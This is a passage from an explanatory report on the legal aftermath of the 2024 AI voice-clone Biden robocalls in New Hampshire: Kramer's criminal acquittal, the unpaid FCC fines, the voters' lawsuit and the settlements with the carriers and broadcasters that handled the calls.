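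Commissioner Nathan Simington dissented from the fine, and the order includes no explanation from him. His objection almost certainly applied to FCC fines generally. In June 2024 the Supreme Court had ruled in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose civil penalties for fraud without a jury trial. In August Simington wrote that he was "obligated to dissent from any decision purporting to impose a monetary forfeiture" until the FCC had worked out what the ruling meant for its own powers, as Broadband Breakfast's *Supreme Court's Jarkesy Ruling Popping up in FCC Enforcement Actions* (2024) reports. He later opposed penalties for pirate radio too, according to Radio World. He did not dispute the violations in the August case, which concerned advertising during children's television, according to Communications Daily's *Simington Vows Dissent From All Cash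 Forfeitures Post-Jarkesy in Kidvid Fine Opposition* (2024). He did not doubt the basic facts in New Hampshire either, having written of the Lingo case in May that the caller ID was "undeniably spoofed" (Simington, 2024, *Statement of Commissioner Nathan Simington*).

The Supreme Court rejected Simington's constitutional objection on June 4, 2026, in a case brought by phone companies the FCC had fined over customers' location data. By eight votes to one, it held that the FCC's fines do not violate the right to a jury, because they are not binding, which means Kramer was free to ignore his. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that no interest accrues on an unpaid fine, nonpayment carries no penalty, and the FCC may not hold the unpaid fine against the person in its other proceedings. If the Justice Department later sues to collect, the person can have a jury.

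### The trial in Belknap County

The criminal case was the more serious threat to Kramer. The New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024) announced the indictment on the day the commissioners approved the proposed fine. Kramer at first faced 26 charges, half of them felonies, according to the Free Speech Project at Georgetown University. Prosecutors had brought the charges in several counties. When a single trial opened in June 2025, 22 remained, 11 of felony voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*. Each felony carried up to seven years in prison and each misdemeanor up to a year in jail.

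Kramer faced voter suppression charges for allegedly trying to prevent or deter people from voting based on "fraudulent, deceptive, misleading or spurious grounds or information". Prosecutor Brendan O'Donnell argued that the message falsely suggested that anyone who voted in January would lose their vote in November. The first half dozen recipients to testify said they took it to mean they should not vote. "How else would one take it?" asked Theodore Bosen, a retired lawyer. O'Donnell cited the father's account, the invented client, and the weeks of silence that ended only when Carpenter spoke up as evidence that Kramer knew he was doing wrong.

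Kramer's lawyer, Thomas Reid, disputed the voter suppression charges by arguing that the primary was not a real election, because the national party had refused to recognize it. He said the recording was Kramer's "opinion and commentary" on that refusal and did not tell anyone not to vote. He disputed the impersonation charges by arguing that the recording never named Biden and that Biden was not a declared candidate in that primary.

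Prosecutors had tried to keep the party dispute out of the trial. In March 2025 Judge Elizabeth Leonard ruled against them, because what the party had done, and what Kramer made of it, could help jurors decide why he acted. But she agreed to accept as fact that New Hampshire had lawfully held its presidential primary on January 23, 2024. The court would tell the jurors this, but they were free to disagree.

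The defense then called David Scanlan, New Hampshire's secretary of state and chief election official. Litterst's *Secretary of State Scanlan testifies in trial of man accused* reports that he said the primary was designed to elect convention delegates, but that the national party decided whether to accept them.

Kramer testified the next day that people kept calling him about using AI in campaigns. He said he was worried about the lack of rules and had made a New Year's resolution to do something about it, and that the robocall would be his "one good deed this year". He said he had no regrets and was positive he had done nothing illegal. Sullivan testified that Kramer had phoned her months after the calls and said he had used her number because he knew she would go to the police and the press. Newsday's *Consultant on trial for AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden* reports that she did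 not believe him and thought he had simply "tried to suppress the vote".

On June 13, 2025, the jury acquitted him of all 22 charges.

### What was peculiar to this primary and what would recur

Jurors do not give reasons, so nobody can say which argument persuaded them. Ramer (2025), in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, infers that they accepted the claims about the straw poll and the missing name. That is plausible, since together the two claims answer all 22 charges. The jurors may also have believed Kramer about his motive, or not felt sure enough to convict.

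The straw poll defense was specific to this primary. In a general election, or a primary that both parties recognize, a lawyer could not persuade a jury that the vote was not real, and the secretary of state would not have to explain whose delegates counted. Biden's absence from the ballot was nearly as unusual. With the same recording, prosecutors would have had a much stronger case in an ordinary primary.

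The impersonation charge had other weaknesses that would recur in future cases. It accused Kramer of falsely representing himself as a candidate, through his own conduct or someone else's. That wording fits a person who phones voters and gives a false name. With a cloned voice, the script can leave out the name because listeners recognize the speaker. The charge also would not fit a call that cloned the voice of a governor or election official who was not running, though such a call might be just as persuasive about whether to vote.

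The wording of the message is a harder problem for prosecutors. The FCC read "save your vote" as a false claim that nobody could vote in both the primary and the general election. A defense lawyer can read the same words as bad tactical advice, which is ordinary political speech. All the recipients who testified had understood that they could vote again in November. The Michigan Supreme Court's 2024 test asks whether a speaker intentionally lied about voting requirements or procedures, and whether Kramer's script meets it would also be a close question. A careful imitator would probably choose wording just as vague.

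Some evidence supports Kramer's claim that he meant the call as a public warning. He told investigators he had picked Sullivan's number because he knew she would "blow it up". More of the evidence suggests he hoped not to be found. He asked his helper to delete emails, which a demonstration would hardly require, and he did not come forward on Monday, while voters still had time to learn the truth. He also told investigators that a known politician's cloned voice brought a "tremendous jump" in responses to polls, so he knew how effective it could be. The next defendant to claim a public warning would face more skepticism, because the danger is now well known. Others could still claim satire or research, and the prosecution would again have to prove intent.

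Choosing witnesses will be a problem in nearly every such case, because juries will tend to hear from the people the call harmed least. People who recognize a fake are the ones who report it, while a voter who believed the message may never learn that it was false, or may not want to say so in court. New Hampshire's law covers attempts, so prosecutors did not have to show that the call kept anyone at home. Every recipient who testified agreed on cross-examination that it had not, and some said they would want to know if their vote "wasn't going to count".

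### Whether the call kept anyone home

No published study appears to have measured the effect on turnout. The only direct evidence is from the recipients who testified at the trial and the three who sued Kramer, all of whom say the call did not stop them voting. For the reason just given, they do not represent the other recipients well. The woman who told Sullivan that the president had phoned her may have believed the recording was genuine, at least that evening.

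The number of people who heard the recording is unclear. The FCC counted 9,581 calls, but Kramer told investigators that he had sent the message to 5,000 registered Democrats. Some households may have received more than one call, and many calls must have gone to answering machines. Biden won the primary as a write-in candidate, and any effect of the calls was probably too small to show up in statewide totals, which change from one primary to the next for many other reasons.

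This call was also corrected unusually fast. Kramer had put a party veteran's number on it, and she spent a day and a half countering the falsehood. Biden's press secretary was able to deny it from the White House podium on the Monday. None of these advantages would help correct a fake message from a county clerk on the night before a local election.

Researchers could in principle get a better answer by comparing turnout among people who received the call with turnout among similar people who did not. They would need access to the call records that Life Corp. gave investigators and to state voter files, which typically show who cast a ballot.

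### The voters' lawsuit

Within three months of the calls, the national and New Hampshire branches of the League of Women Voters and three voters sued Kramer, Lingo, Life Corp. and Voice Broadcasting in federal court. The companies settled in the spring of 2025. Kramer predicted that the suit would not "get anywhere", according to CyberScoop's *Democratic operative behind Biden AI robocall says lawsuit won't 'get anywhere'* (2024), and he never filed an answer. The plaintiffs had to overcome what the court called his "apparent efforts to avoid service" to deliver the legal papers to him.

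In August 2024 the court declared Kramer in default. A defendant in default concedes the facts that the plaintiffs allege, so the judge decides only whether those facts amount to a violation and what the remedy should be. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), issued by Magistrate Judge Talesha Saint-Marc in October 2025, found for the plaintiffs on all four claims. Kramer's acquittal did not prevent this, because the civil claims rested on different statutes and the plaintiffs only had to show that their account was more likely true than not.

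The Voting Rights Act claim was the most ambitious because the fake Biden was friendly throughout. The plaintiffs argued that the message implied a threat, since listeners could conclude that they would lose their November vote if they voted in January, or that voting in January would hurt Biden's chances. When Life and Voice Broadcasting tried to have the case dismissed, the court accepted that this could count as an attempt to intimidate or coerce. That ruling carries more weight than the later default judgment because opposing lawyers had argued against it.

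Caren Short of the League called the outcome a "critical precedent against the weaponization of artificial intelligence in elections", Insurance Journal reports. That description is generous, because nobody defended Kramer's side of the case and Saint-Marc did not decide whether private citizens can sue under Section 11(b). Federal courts disagree about that, so she assumed for this case that they can. A future defendant with a lawyer could contest that assumption.

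The damages came from the other three claims. The TCPA allows a person $500 for an unlawful call, and each of the two New Hampshire laws allows $1,000, which made $2,500 for each voter. Saint-Marc tripled this to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly, bringing the total for the three voters to $22,500. She relied on the FCC's findings as persuasive evidence of his state of mind, so the $6 million fine, though unpaid, helped the voters triple their damages.

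The award was small because only three voters sued. If each of the 9,581 calls had led to a successful claim on the same terms, Kramer would have owed about $72 million, twelve times the FCC's fine. But few people will join a federal lawsuit over a recording they deleted.

### The injunction and the refusal to pay

The district court entered judgment on November 21, 2025, 22 months after the calls. Besides awarding damages, it permanently barred Kramer from similar conduct anywhere in the United States. The plaintiffs also wanted the court to order him, in general terms, to obey the statutes he had broken. Saint-Marc considered that too vague, because someone who can face contempt proceedings needs to know exactly what the order forbids.

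Her recommended text listed five prohibitions. One forbids a deceptive and coercive robocall scheme that makes voters afraid or reluctant to vote. Free Speech For People, a legal group that represented the plaintiffs, quotes this prohibition from the final injunction. Another bars Kramer from knowingly displaying misleading caller ID on any election call. It is stricter than the federal law the FCC used because it does not require proof of intent to defraud.

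The ban on faked recordings may be narrower than it appears because it applies only to calls made with an automatic dialing system as the TCPA defines one. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2021, that definition has excluded most equipment that simply dials from a stored list, and Kramer supplied such a list in 2024. The other prohibitions would probably still cover a repeat of that scheme, but the injunction restrains only Kramer.

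Kramer said he would not pay the voters. "I never responded to them because I was already acquitted on 22 counts," he wrote in an email, and he called the lawsuit a publicity stunt. During his trial, he had told the Associated Press that he would not pay the FCC either. When the FCC imposed that fine, its chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, warned anyone planning such calls that "we will find you and you will pay". Investigators had taken 17 days to trace the New Hampshire calls.

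Kramer is already legally bound to pay the civil judgment, which gathers interest, and the voters can ask the court to help them collect it. Courtney Hostetler of Free Speech For People said the plaintiffs would explore further action if he did not pay, though pursuing him in New Orleans for $22,500 could easily cost more than it brings in. He will owe the FCC's $6 million fine only if the Justice Department sues him and wins.

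Little seems to have happened to Kramer since. In a February 2026 update to *Individual Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls*, Werner (2024) reported that he was still refusing to pay the fine and that no final federal resolution had been announced. The Justice Department has until late September 2029, five years from the date of the order, to sue.

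## Payment records: how much of the fines was collected

Kramer's refusal to pay is typical of people the FCC fines over robocalls. In its December 2025 report to Congress, the FCC said that neither it nor the attorney general collected any forfeiture penalties or criminal fines in 2024 under section 227, the part of federal communications law that contains both the TCPA and the Truth in Caller ID Act. That statement does not cover settlements with phone companies under other rules, such as Lingo's settlement over call signatures.

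The FCC had not published its report covering 2025 by early December 2026. It has issued these reports between December 22 and 27 every year since 2021, and in March 2026 it asked for data on 2025 tracebacks by May 1, so the next one will probably appear soon.

Until 2023, each December report included data up to the end of November, but the 2024 edition contained nothing about 2024. In Commsrisk's *FCC Withheld Data from 2024 Robocall Report to US Government*, the trade journalist Eric Priezkalns guesses that the agency's departing Democratic leaders were embarrassed by how few fines they had issued. That seems less likely now, because the 2025 edition, issued under Republican leadership, also stops at the end of the previous calendar year. Under this schedule, a payment made in January can stay out of the record for almost two years.

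### The ten unpaid fines

The FCC has listed ten unpaid fines, totaling roughly $910 million, that it has referred to the Justice Department since 2018. The deadlines in the table fall five years after each forfeiture order.

| Who the FCC fined | Fine (rounded) | Referral | Suit by the Justice Department | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adrian Abramovich and his companies | $120 million | August 2018 | Deadline passed in 2023 | None by March 2019, none in 2024 |
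| Philip Roesel and Best Insurance Contracts | $82 million | December 2018 | Deadline passed in 2023 | None by March 2019, none in 2024 |
| Affordable Enterprises of Arizona | $37.5 million | February 2021 | Deadline passed in 2025 | None in 2024 |
| Scott Rhodes | $9.9 million | March 2021 | Sued in September 2021, won in March 2024 | None in 2024 |
| Kenneth Moser | $10 million | March 2023 | Deadline passed in 2025 | None in 2024 |
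| John Spiller, Jakob Mears and their companies | $225 million | June 2023 | Deadline passed in 2026 | None in 2024 |
| Jack Burkman, Jacob Wohl and Burkman's firm | $5.1 million | July 2023 | Possible until June 2028 | None in 2024 |
| Sumco Panama and related companies | $300 million | September 2023 | Possible until 2028 | None in 2024 |
| Thomas Dorsher and his companies | $116 million | November 2023 | Possible until 2028 | None in 2024 |
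| Steve Kramer | $6 million | December 2024 | Possible until September 2029 | None in 2024; says he will not pay |

Most of the money in these fines is for sales calls. Abramovich's operation made almost 100 million spoofed calls in three months to sell timeshares and travel packages, according to Fox Business' *FCC fine of $120M for nearly 100 million robocalls in three months*. Spiller and Mears, two Texas telemarketers, made about a billion calls selling health insurance, according to the law firm newsletter *FCC's Acting Chairwoman Rosenworcel to Continue the Agency's Anti-Robocall Work* (2021). Four of the ten cases, those of Kramer, Burkman and Wohl, Rhodes, and Moser, involve political messages, and their fines total about $31 million. Moser's calls attacked a candidate for the California legislature in 2018.

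The FCC issued eight forfeiture orders under section 227 from 2020 to 2024. All eight are in the table, so nobody fined under those orders paid without a referral.

The Justice Department actively pursued collection in only two of the nine cases referred to it before Kramer's, according to the Congressional Research Service. One is Rhodes's, and the Service does not name the other, so one of the five cases whose deadline to sue has passed may still be in court. The government has lost the right to sue in the rest of those five. The five fines come to about $475 million, more than half the total.

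The FCC referred Abramovich's fine to the Justice Department within months, but waited more than two years to refer the fines against Moser, Spiller and Mears. That left the department less than three years to find the defendants, check their assets and prepare a case. The FCC took only about two months to refer Kramer's fine.

### The older figures

From 2015 to early 2019, the FCC ordered people to pay $208.4 million for breaking the rules on robocalls and telemarketing. The government had collected $6,790 of that, about $33 per million. The figures come from FCC records that the *Wall Street Journal* obtained in 2019 through a freedom of information request. Fox News' *The FCC has fined robocallers $208 million. It's collected $6,790* reprints the opening of the *Journal*'s article.

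The same article reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that runs the National Do Not Call Registry, had won court judgments worth $1.5 billion since 2004, including refunds for defrauded consumers as well as penalties. It had collected $121 million, about 8 percent. Later summaries have mixed up the two agencies. For example, *Report Says Most Robocall-Related Fines Are Not Being Paid*, published by *In Compliance Magazine*, attributes the $1.5 billion to the FCC, which makes the FCC's collection rate appear more than two thousand times higher than it was.

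The two rates measure different things, because the FTC's total consists of sums that courts had already ordered people to pay, while the FCC's consists of its own orders, which no court had yet enforced. The FTC's 8 percent is therefore a rough guide to what the FCC might recover if all its fines became court judgments. It is probably too high an estimate for fines against individuals, because the FTC also sues businesses with bank accounts and customers to refund.

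More recent FTC totals are hard to compare. In early 2026, National Law Review reported more than $178 million in civil penalties and $112 million in refunds and surrendered profits from 147 resolved cases, while the law firm Orrick (2026) put the amount collected from violators at nearly $400 million. One or both totals may mix money ordered with money paid, a common mistake in this field.

### Scott Rhodes, from fine to judgment

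Rhodes's case is the best available guide to what would happen if the Justice Department sued Kramer. In 2018 Rhodes, who lived in Idaho and Montana, made thousands of racist robocalls around the country, with false local numbers on the caller ID. Hundreds went to the area around Brooklyn, Iowa, after a local woman was murdered. More than 2,000 went to Charlottesville, Virginia, during the prosecution of a man who had killed a woman at a far-right rally there.

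The FCC fined Rhodes $9,918,000 in January 2021, or $2,000 for each of 4,959 calls, the same rate it later applied to Kramer. The government sued in federal court in Montana that September. Jessica Rosenworcel, then the FCC's acting chairwoman, promised in the Justice Department's *Department of Justice Files Suit to Recover Forfeiture Penalty* to "stand by this fine and demand payment". Two years later, the government asked the judge to rule without a trial because the evidence was not in dispute. On March 19, 2024, the judge ordered Rhodes to pay the full amount and barred him from breaking the robocall and caller ID laws again.

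In the Justice Department's *Federal Court Enters $9.9M Penalty and Injunction Against Man*, Jesse Laslovich, the US attorney for Montana, says that the person behind such calls "usually escapes accountability", but "not this time". Rhodes had told the court that he could not pay. According to *End of Rhodes?* (Troutman, 2024), he had not raised this with the FCC, and the judge was unmoved because the fine was far below the legal maximum.

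Rhodes lost his appeal on June 9, 2026. In *United States v. Rhodes* (2026), three Ninth Circuit judges rejected his defense that he had not placed the calls himself, because the law covers anyone who causes a misleading number to appear. They also found the fine proportionate. On free speech, they held that he was liable for the deceptive numbers and the harm they caused, whatever opinions the recordings expressed. A free-speech defense delayed the Michigan prosecution of Burkman and Wohl for nearly five years, so a spoofing case may be a quicker way to punish a political caller who used a false number. The ruling is unpublished, however, so it does not bind later courts.

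The Congressional Research Service wrote in May 2026 that the Justice Department had "recovered" the $9.9 million in 2024. That seems to be a mistake, because its source is the department's announcement of the judgment, and the FCC told Congress that nobody collected anything that year. A judgment creates a debt that the government can enforce, for instance by placing a lien on property, but the government still has to find property or income to take. No payment by Rhodes since then has come to light.

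The case took four years and nine months from the start of the lawsuit to the end of the appeal. If the Justice Department sued Kramer just before its deadline and his case took as long, it would end in mid-2034, ten years after the New Hampshire primary.

### What FCC v. AT&T saved and weakened

Five days before Rhodes lost his appeal, the Supreme Court issued the ruling that left Kramer free to ignore his fine. The case concerned FCC fines of about $57 million against AT&T and about $47 million against Verizon over customers' location data. Both companies paid, then asked appeals courts to cancel the fines because no jury had heard the evidence. AT&T won in one court and Verizon lost in another.

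The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution preserves the right to a jury in civil suits. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for eight justices in the Supreme Court's *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026), reasoned in three steps:

1. The amendment does not fix the stage at which a jury must hear a case. A person need only have the chance to demand one before a decision about their legal obligations becomes final.
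2. A forfeiture order is not final in this sense, because it creates no duty to pay and the FCC has no power to collect.
3. If the Justice Department sues, the trial starts afresh, as though the FCC had never found any facts, and a jury can have the last word before anyone has to pay.

Roberts used the same reasoning to distinguish *Jarkesy*, the 2024 decision against the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC could take money directly from a person's wages or tax refund without a jury ever deciding whether the person had broken the law. Some lower courts had made defendants in FCC cases accept the agency's reading of the law, but the justices ruled that defendants can contest it, as well as the facts, at the new trial, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Forfeiture Regime, Clarifying Limits of Jarkesy* (2026) explains.

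The decision lets the FCC go on investigating, publishing its findings and naming an amount. If AT&T had won, Kramer and everyone else in the table could have challenged their fines on the same ground, and the Justice Department might have had no basis for a lawsuit.

But the FCC now has less power to get people to pay voluntarily. Clarence Thomas, the only dissenter, agreed with the other justices about juries. According to the Congressional Research Service, though, he would have given the carriers their money back because they had paid in the good-faith belief that they had to. *FCC Not Interested in $57 Million Refund for AT&T* (Neenan, 2026) reports that large carriers are now trying to recover about $200 million in fines and that the FCC is resisting.

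Lawyers disagree about how many companies will now refuse to pay. The Congressional Research Service thinks more of them may wait for a lawsuit that might never come. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm that advises phone companies, thinks the FCC keeps considerable leverage because its proceedings are long and unpleasant, so a company may prefer to settle. Both views are plausible for a company that deals with the FCC every year, but a political consultant needs no license from the agency and has much less reason to stay on good terms with it.

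The ruling mostly confirmed what robocallers were already doing. It does make Kramer's silence look less foolish than it did in 2024, because defendants in a collection suit can raise arguments and evidence they never gave the FCC. The government would have strong evidence against Kramer, who has admitted choosing Kathy Sullivan's number. Rhodes's case also shows that a judge can rule without a trial when nobody disputes the facts. Kramer could still dispute his intent, as he did at his criminal trial, but the government would face a lower standard of proof.

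### Why the money does not arrive

Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ's Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026) describes the Justice Department's decision to sue as the "practical gateway" to enforcement. The Congressional Research Service reports that the department often cannot find the people it would sue or ranks other cases higher. In a collection suit over robocalls, the department has to prove thousands of calls again, possibly against someone with no money, so a prosecutor with a full docket has good reasons not to bring one. When the department does act, it often settles for less than the FCC's figure, according to *Battle Over Collection of Robocall Fines Illustrates Broader Enforcement Issues*, the law firm Kelley Drye's response to the *Journal*'s investigation.

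In election cases, the department's discretion also carries a risk of partisanship, because the attorney general serves a president whose party may have gained or lost from the call. There is no evidence that politics decided any of the ten referrals, but an outsider could not easily tell a partisan decision from one caused by a shortage of staff.

Many of the people fined could not pay. The law requires the FCC to consider a person's ability to pay, but in its robocall cases the agency gave more weight to the seriousness of the conduct. Kelley Drye argues that the FCC "very likely knew" that some of these fines were uncollectible, and imposed them to send a message, set a precedent or drive the companies out of business. The FCC's spokesman partly conceded this in 2019, telling the *Journal* that many targets were individuals or small operations that could not pay in full.

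Other agencies handle poor defendants differently. In one telemarketing case, the FTC proposed a $3.38 million judgment and agreed to suspend part of it once the defendants paid $7,500. If they had lied about their finances, they would owe the full amount at once. In January 2024, the Justice Department made a similar settlement with a company it accused of helping to place billions of illegal robocalls. The company accepted a $10 million penalty but paid nothing because it had no money. These settlements collect almost nothing either, but they give the government a binding order that it can revive if hidden assets turn up.

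Operators can also easily close a company and open another under a new name, and some companies are abroad, where seizing assets is slow. The referral for Spiller and Mears lists seven businesses, one of them labeled "Cayman". The Sumco referral names ten companies, including one with a Panamanian name and one with a Hungarian suffix.

Companies that can pay mostly settle before the FCC issues a forfeiture order, because they need a good relationship with their regulator. Most people who receive an order have no money or see no reason to cooperate. Collection rates for forfeiture orders therefore understate how much FCC enforcement collects overall, but they are the right measure for callers like Kramer, who never negotiated.

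Investigators know who the political callers Kramer, Burkman and Wohl are, and all three live in the United States, which should make their fines easier to collect than the telemarketers'. New York's settlement with Burkman and Wohl offered them a large discount for paying on time. The FCC's order against the same two men offers no such discount.

### Bills to let the FCC sue

The most direct proposal is the *FCC Legal Enforcement Act* (S. 1025), which Senator Ben Ray Luján and five other Democrats introduced in March 2025. It would let the FCC sue in its own name, with its own lawyers, if the Justice Department had not sued within 120 days of a referral under section 227. The FCC would decide which cases to bring, and its investigators know the evidence.

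The bill would probably do less for election cases. It tells the FCC to give priority to fines above $25 million, and all four political callers in the table owe less than that. The FCC could still sue them, but only after pursuing Sumco, Dorsher and any other large case still within its deadline. The bill also keeps the five-year limit and the new trial, and gives the agency no money for lawyers. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress would need to fund extra staff, or could instead direct the Justice Department to give robocall cases higher priority.

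PolicySoup's *S. 1025 (119th) Bill Overview* shows that the bill is still in committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. A similar bill failed in the previous Congress.

Another bill, the QUIET Act, would double the maximum penalty for certain violations that involve using AI to impersonate someone with intent to defraud or cause harm. This would change little for a caller like Kramer, because the FCC fined him far less than the existing maximum and he has paid nothing.

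A third approach is to secure money in advance. A Senate bill, S. 2666, would require phone companies to post a $100,000 bond before transmitting calls in the United States. This would avoid the problem of finding the caller's assets, but it would put the cost on many small firms that have done nothing wrong. The bond would cover less than 2 percent of Kramer's fine.

### The case for fines that nobody pays

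The FCC has long argued that its fines are worth imposing even when it is unlikely to collect them. "Fines serve to penalize bad conduct and deter future misconduct," its spokesman told the *Journal*. The agency applied the same reasoning to Rhodes, whom it considered unlikely to stop without a substantial penalty.

This argument is partly right. A forfeiture order is a public record of who made the calls and how, which warns phone companies about a customer they may want to refuse. It can help private plaintiffs, as Kramer's order helped the New Hampshire voters triple their damages. It also allows a lawsuit that can end in an injunction, as Rhodes's did, and a court can punish someone for violating an injunction even if they are too poor to pay a fine. The last two benefits, though, came from courts rather than from the size of the fine.

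Margot Saunders of the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, told the *Journal* that public enforcement was "a joke" because there were so many calls and callers. She was complaining about the odds of punishment, which bigger fines don't raise. A large fine can still alarm someone who reads only the headline, but anyone who looks further or asks a lawyer can now learn that the Supreme Court has said the order does not require them to pay.

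## Penalties on phone companies and what call data show

Lingo Telecom, which originated 3,978 of the fake Biden calls, is the only party in the New Hampshire case that has agreed to pay the government a penalty. It had reasons to cooperate that Kramer lacked, since it sells phone service nationwide, holds an FCC authorization for international calls, and depends on other carriers to accept its traffic.

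### Lingo's settlement

On February 6, 2024, 16 days after the calls, the FCC's Enforcement Bureau ordered Lingo to stop originating illegal robocalls. The same day, it told every other US phone company that they could refuse all of Lingo's calls without legal risk if Lingo had not dealt with the problem within 48 hours. Lingo replied the next day. Losing access to other networks would be much worse for a phone company than a fine.

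In February, Lingo told the FCC that one of its switches had "inadvertently signed" the calls with an A-level attestation. In March, answering a subpoena, it said instead that its policy was to give A-level attestations to any customer that had promised, as Life Corp. had, to check its own clients' numbers. The FCC wrote that it remained unclear which account was accurate, and that Lingo had apparently broken the rule either way.

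In May 2024 the commissioners proposed fining Lingo $2 million, or $1,000 for each of the 2,000 calls their staff had verified. The legal maximum was $24,496 a call. Shortly before the FCC published the proposal, Lingo disclosed that it had given A-level signatures to 13,235 calls from Life that displayed Kathy Sullivan's number, more than the 9,581 calls the FCC attributed to the whole campaign. Staff had no time to check the new figure, so the commissioners left it out. At $1,000 a call, a fine based on all 13,235 calls would have been about $13 million.

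Lingo settled for $1 million on August 21, 2024, seven months after the calls. The consent decree in the FCC's *Order* (2024) set four payments over a year. The FCC closed its investigation and promised not to use the same facts to question Lingo's fitness to hold its licenses. In return, Lingo accepted the amount as a debt, agreed to pay interest if it missed a deadline, and gave up its right to a fresh trial if the government sued to enforce the decree. The FCC has none of these advantages against Kramer. No missed payment by Lingo is publicly known.

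Lingo also had to adopt a compliance plan with these duties:

- Caller ID: give an A-level signature only to calls from numbers that Lingo itself supplied to the caller.
- Customers: before selling the type of internet phone line that Life used, collect and check the buyer's legal name, address, phone number and line of business, and confirm that no court or agency has ruled against the buyer over robocalls. A business customer must also prove that it is in good standing and that its representative can act for it.
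- Other phone companies: before carrying another provider's calls, make the same checks, look up its filing in the Robocall Mitigation Database, and confirm with the Industry Traceback Group that it answered traceback requests on time over the past year. The provider must also have contracts that forbid its own customers to send illegal calls.
- Payment: refuse cash, gift cards and cryptocurrency.
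- Staff: appoint a senior manager as compliance officer, write a manual and train employees every year.
- Reporting: tell the FCC about any breach within 15 days, and file a sworn compliance report after 90 days and then annually.

Most of these duties expire in August 2027, though the FCC can add a year for each breach.

The plan would probably not have stopped Kramer. Under the caller ID rule, his calls would have received a B-level signature at best, which might have led some voters' phone companies to label them as suspicious. But Life was a real company that had been Lingo's customer for 16 years, and it would probably have passed most of the customer checks. The plan does not require Lingo to find out who Life's clients are or to listen to their recordings.

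In its original notice, the FCC argued that Lingo "would have likely discovered the hoax" if it had followed know-your-customer principles. That is plausible if Lingo had looked up the particular number, because the account belonged to Sullivan's spouse and had no connection with Life. But the plan only bars Lingo from vouching for such a number and does not require Lingo to investigate it.

The law firm Perkins Coie's *FCC Fines Telecom That Transmitted AI-Generated Deepfake Robocalls Impersonating President Biden* (2024) observes that nothing in the settlement indicates that Lingo knew the content of the calls. Lingo paid a penalty for signing calls carelessly, and a carrier can avoid that penalty by signing more cautiously, without learning what is in the messages it carries.

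### Lingo after the settlement

Eight months later, on April 9, 2025, the Anti-Robocall Multistate Litigation Task Force (2025), through which 51 attorneys general investigate phone companies, sent Lingo a "second and final" warning. The task force counted at least 630 traceback notices to Lingo since January 2019, for calls that impersonated the Social Security Administration, Amazon and others. Lingo had received more than 105 of these since the task force's first warning in November 2023.

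The task force treated the number of traceback notices sent to Lingo as proof that the company had not changed. But Lingo received roughly 12 notices a month from August 2022 until the first warning and about six a month over the next 17 months, which suggests some improvement. The figures do not separate the months before the FCC settlement from those after it, so they cannot show whether the $1 million penalty had a separate effect. The number of notices also depends on which calls the Industry Traceback Group decides to trace.

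The clearest evidence from after the settlement comes from ZipDX, a conference-call company that also records suspicious robocalls. In the six months before the April letter, it identified 120 such calls that Lingo had transmitted. Lingo had signed all of them at the C level, which meant that it had received them unsigned from another provider and was no longer vouching for the callers.

### The companies that handled the recording

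Life Corp. and Voice Broadcasting, the affiliated companies that sent out Kramer's message, do not appear to have paid a fine to any regulator, but they did face the League of Women Voters lawsuit. In 2024 the League asked the court to restrain the companies while the case went on. Life Corporation (2024) objected that this would force it to review every message sent with its leased equipment, which it called "sweeping, unworkable, and unjustified". The court refused the request after a magistrate judge found that it was too vague and that the plaintiffs had not shown they would suffer irreparable harm without the order.

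The companies then asked the court to dismiss the whole case, arguing that Kramer alone was responsible for the content. Judge Steven McAuliffe ruled against them on March 26, 2025. He wrote in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Order* (2025) that Voice Broadcasting had suggested the closing opt-out sentence, which "strongly implies" that it was familiar with the message and had noticed that something was missing.

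The companies also argued that they had not "initiated" the calls, as the TCPA requires. McAuliffe assumed for the moment that they had not, but held that they might still be liable, depending on how much they knew and how involved they were. He relied on FCC guidance that willfully helping with fraudulent spoofing counts against a company. National Law Review's *New Hampshire Deepfake Scandal TCPA Lawsuit* (2025) summarizes the guidance as a warning that calling platforms cannot simply "blame their customers".

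The companies' last defense was that political calls to landlines do not need the recipient's consent. McAuliffe replied that such calls must still give people a working way to opt out, and this call told them to phone Sullivan. The use of her number therefore counted against the companies both as evidence of what they knew and as a breach of the rules.

At that stage a judge has to accept the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so McAuliffe did not find either company liable. But the ruling exposed the companies to a possible trial, and six weeks later they signed a settlement. On the day of the ruling, the League dropped its claims against Lingo for good. The League of Women Voters' *Joint Stipulation of Dismissal with Prejudice* (2025) records that neither side would pay the other's costs.

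McAuliffe approved the settlement with Life and Voice Broadcasting on May 23, 2025. In the *Consent Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, 2025), the companies acknowledge that the Biden call "had the potential to intimidate voters" and accept controls over future campaigns. A client must sign a statement for each caller ID number it wants to display, and software must confirm that the client using the number is the one that signed for it. An employee must then listen to the recording and approve or reject the campaign before any calls go out. If the employee finds spoofing or an intimidating message, the companies must cancel the contract without a refund, stop doing business with the client and alert the authorities. Trained compliance staff must be on duty throughout legal calling hours.

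Life had thus agreed to do what it had called unworkable a year earlier. The human review is the control most likely to have caught Kramer, because anyone who played the recording would have heard a president's voice telling people not to vote that Tuesday. The caller ID check is weaker because it compares the client's number with the client's own statement, so a client who lies will pass. Human review can also fail, since Voice Broadcasting apparently knew the 2024 recording well enough to suggest an addition. But reviewers now have training in spotting deceptive messages and a duty to stop them, and the court can punish the companies for contempt if they ignore that duty.

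The settlement required no payment to the voters and has no end date. Unlike Lingo, the two companies do not have to file compliance reports, so outsiders might learn of a lapse only when another deceptive call reaches voters. The judgment names only these two companies, and a client they reject can try another broadcaster.

### Know-your-customer cases against other carriers

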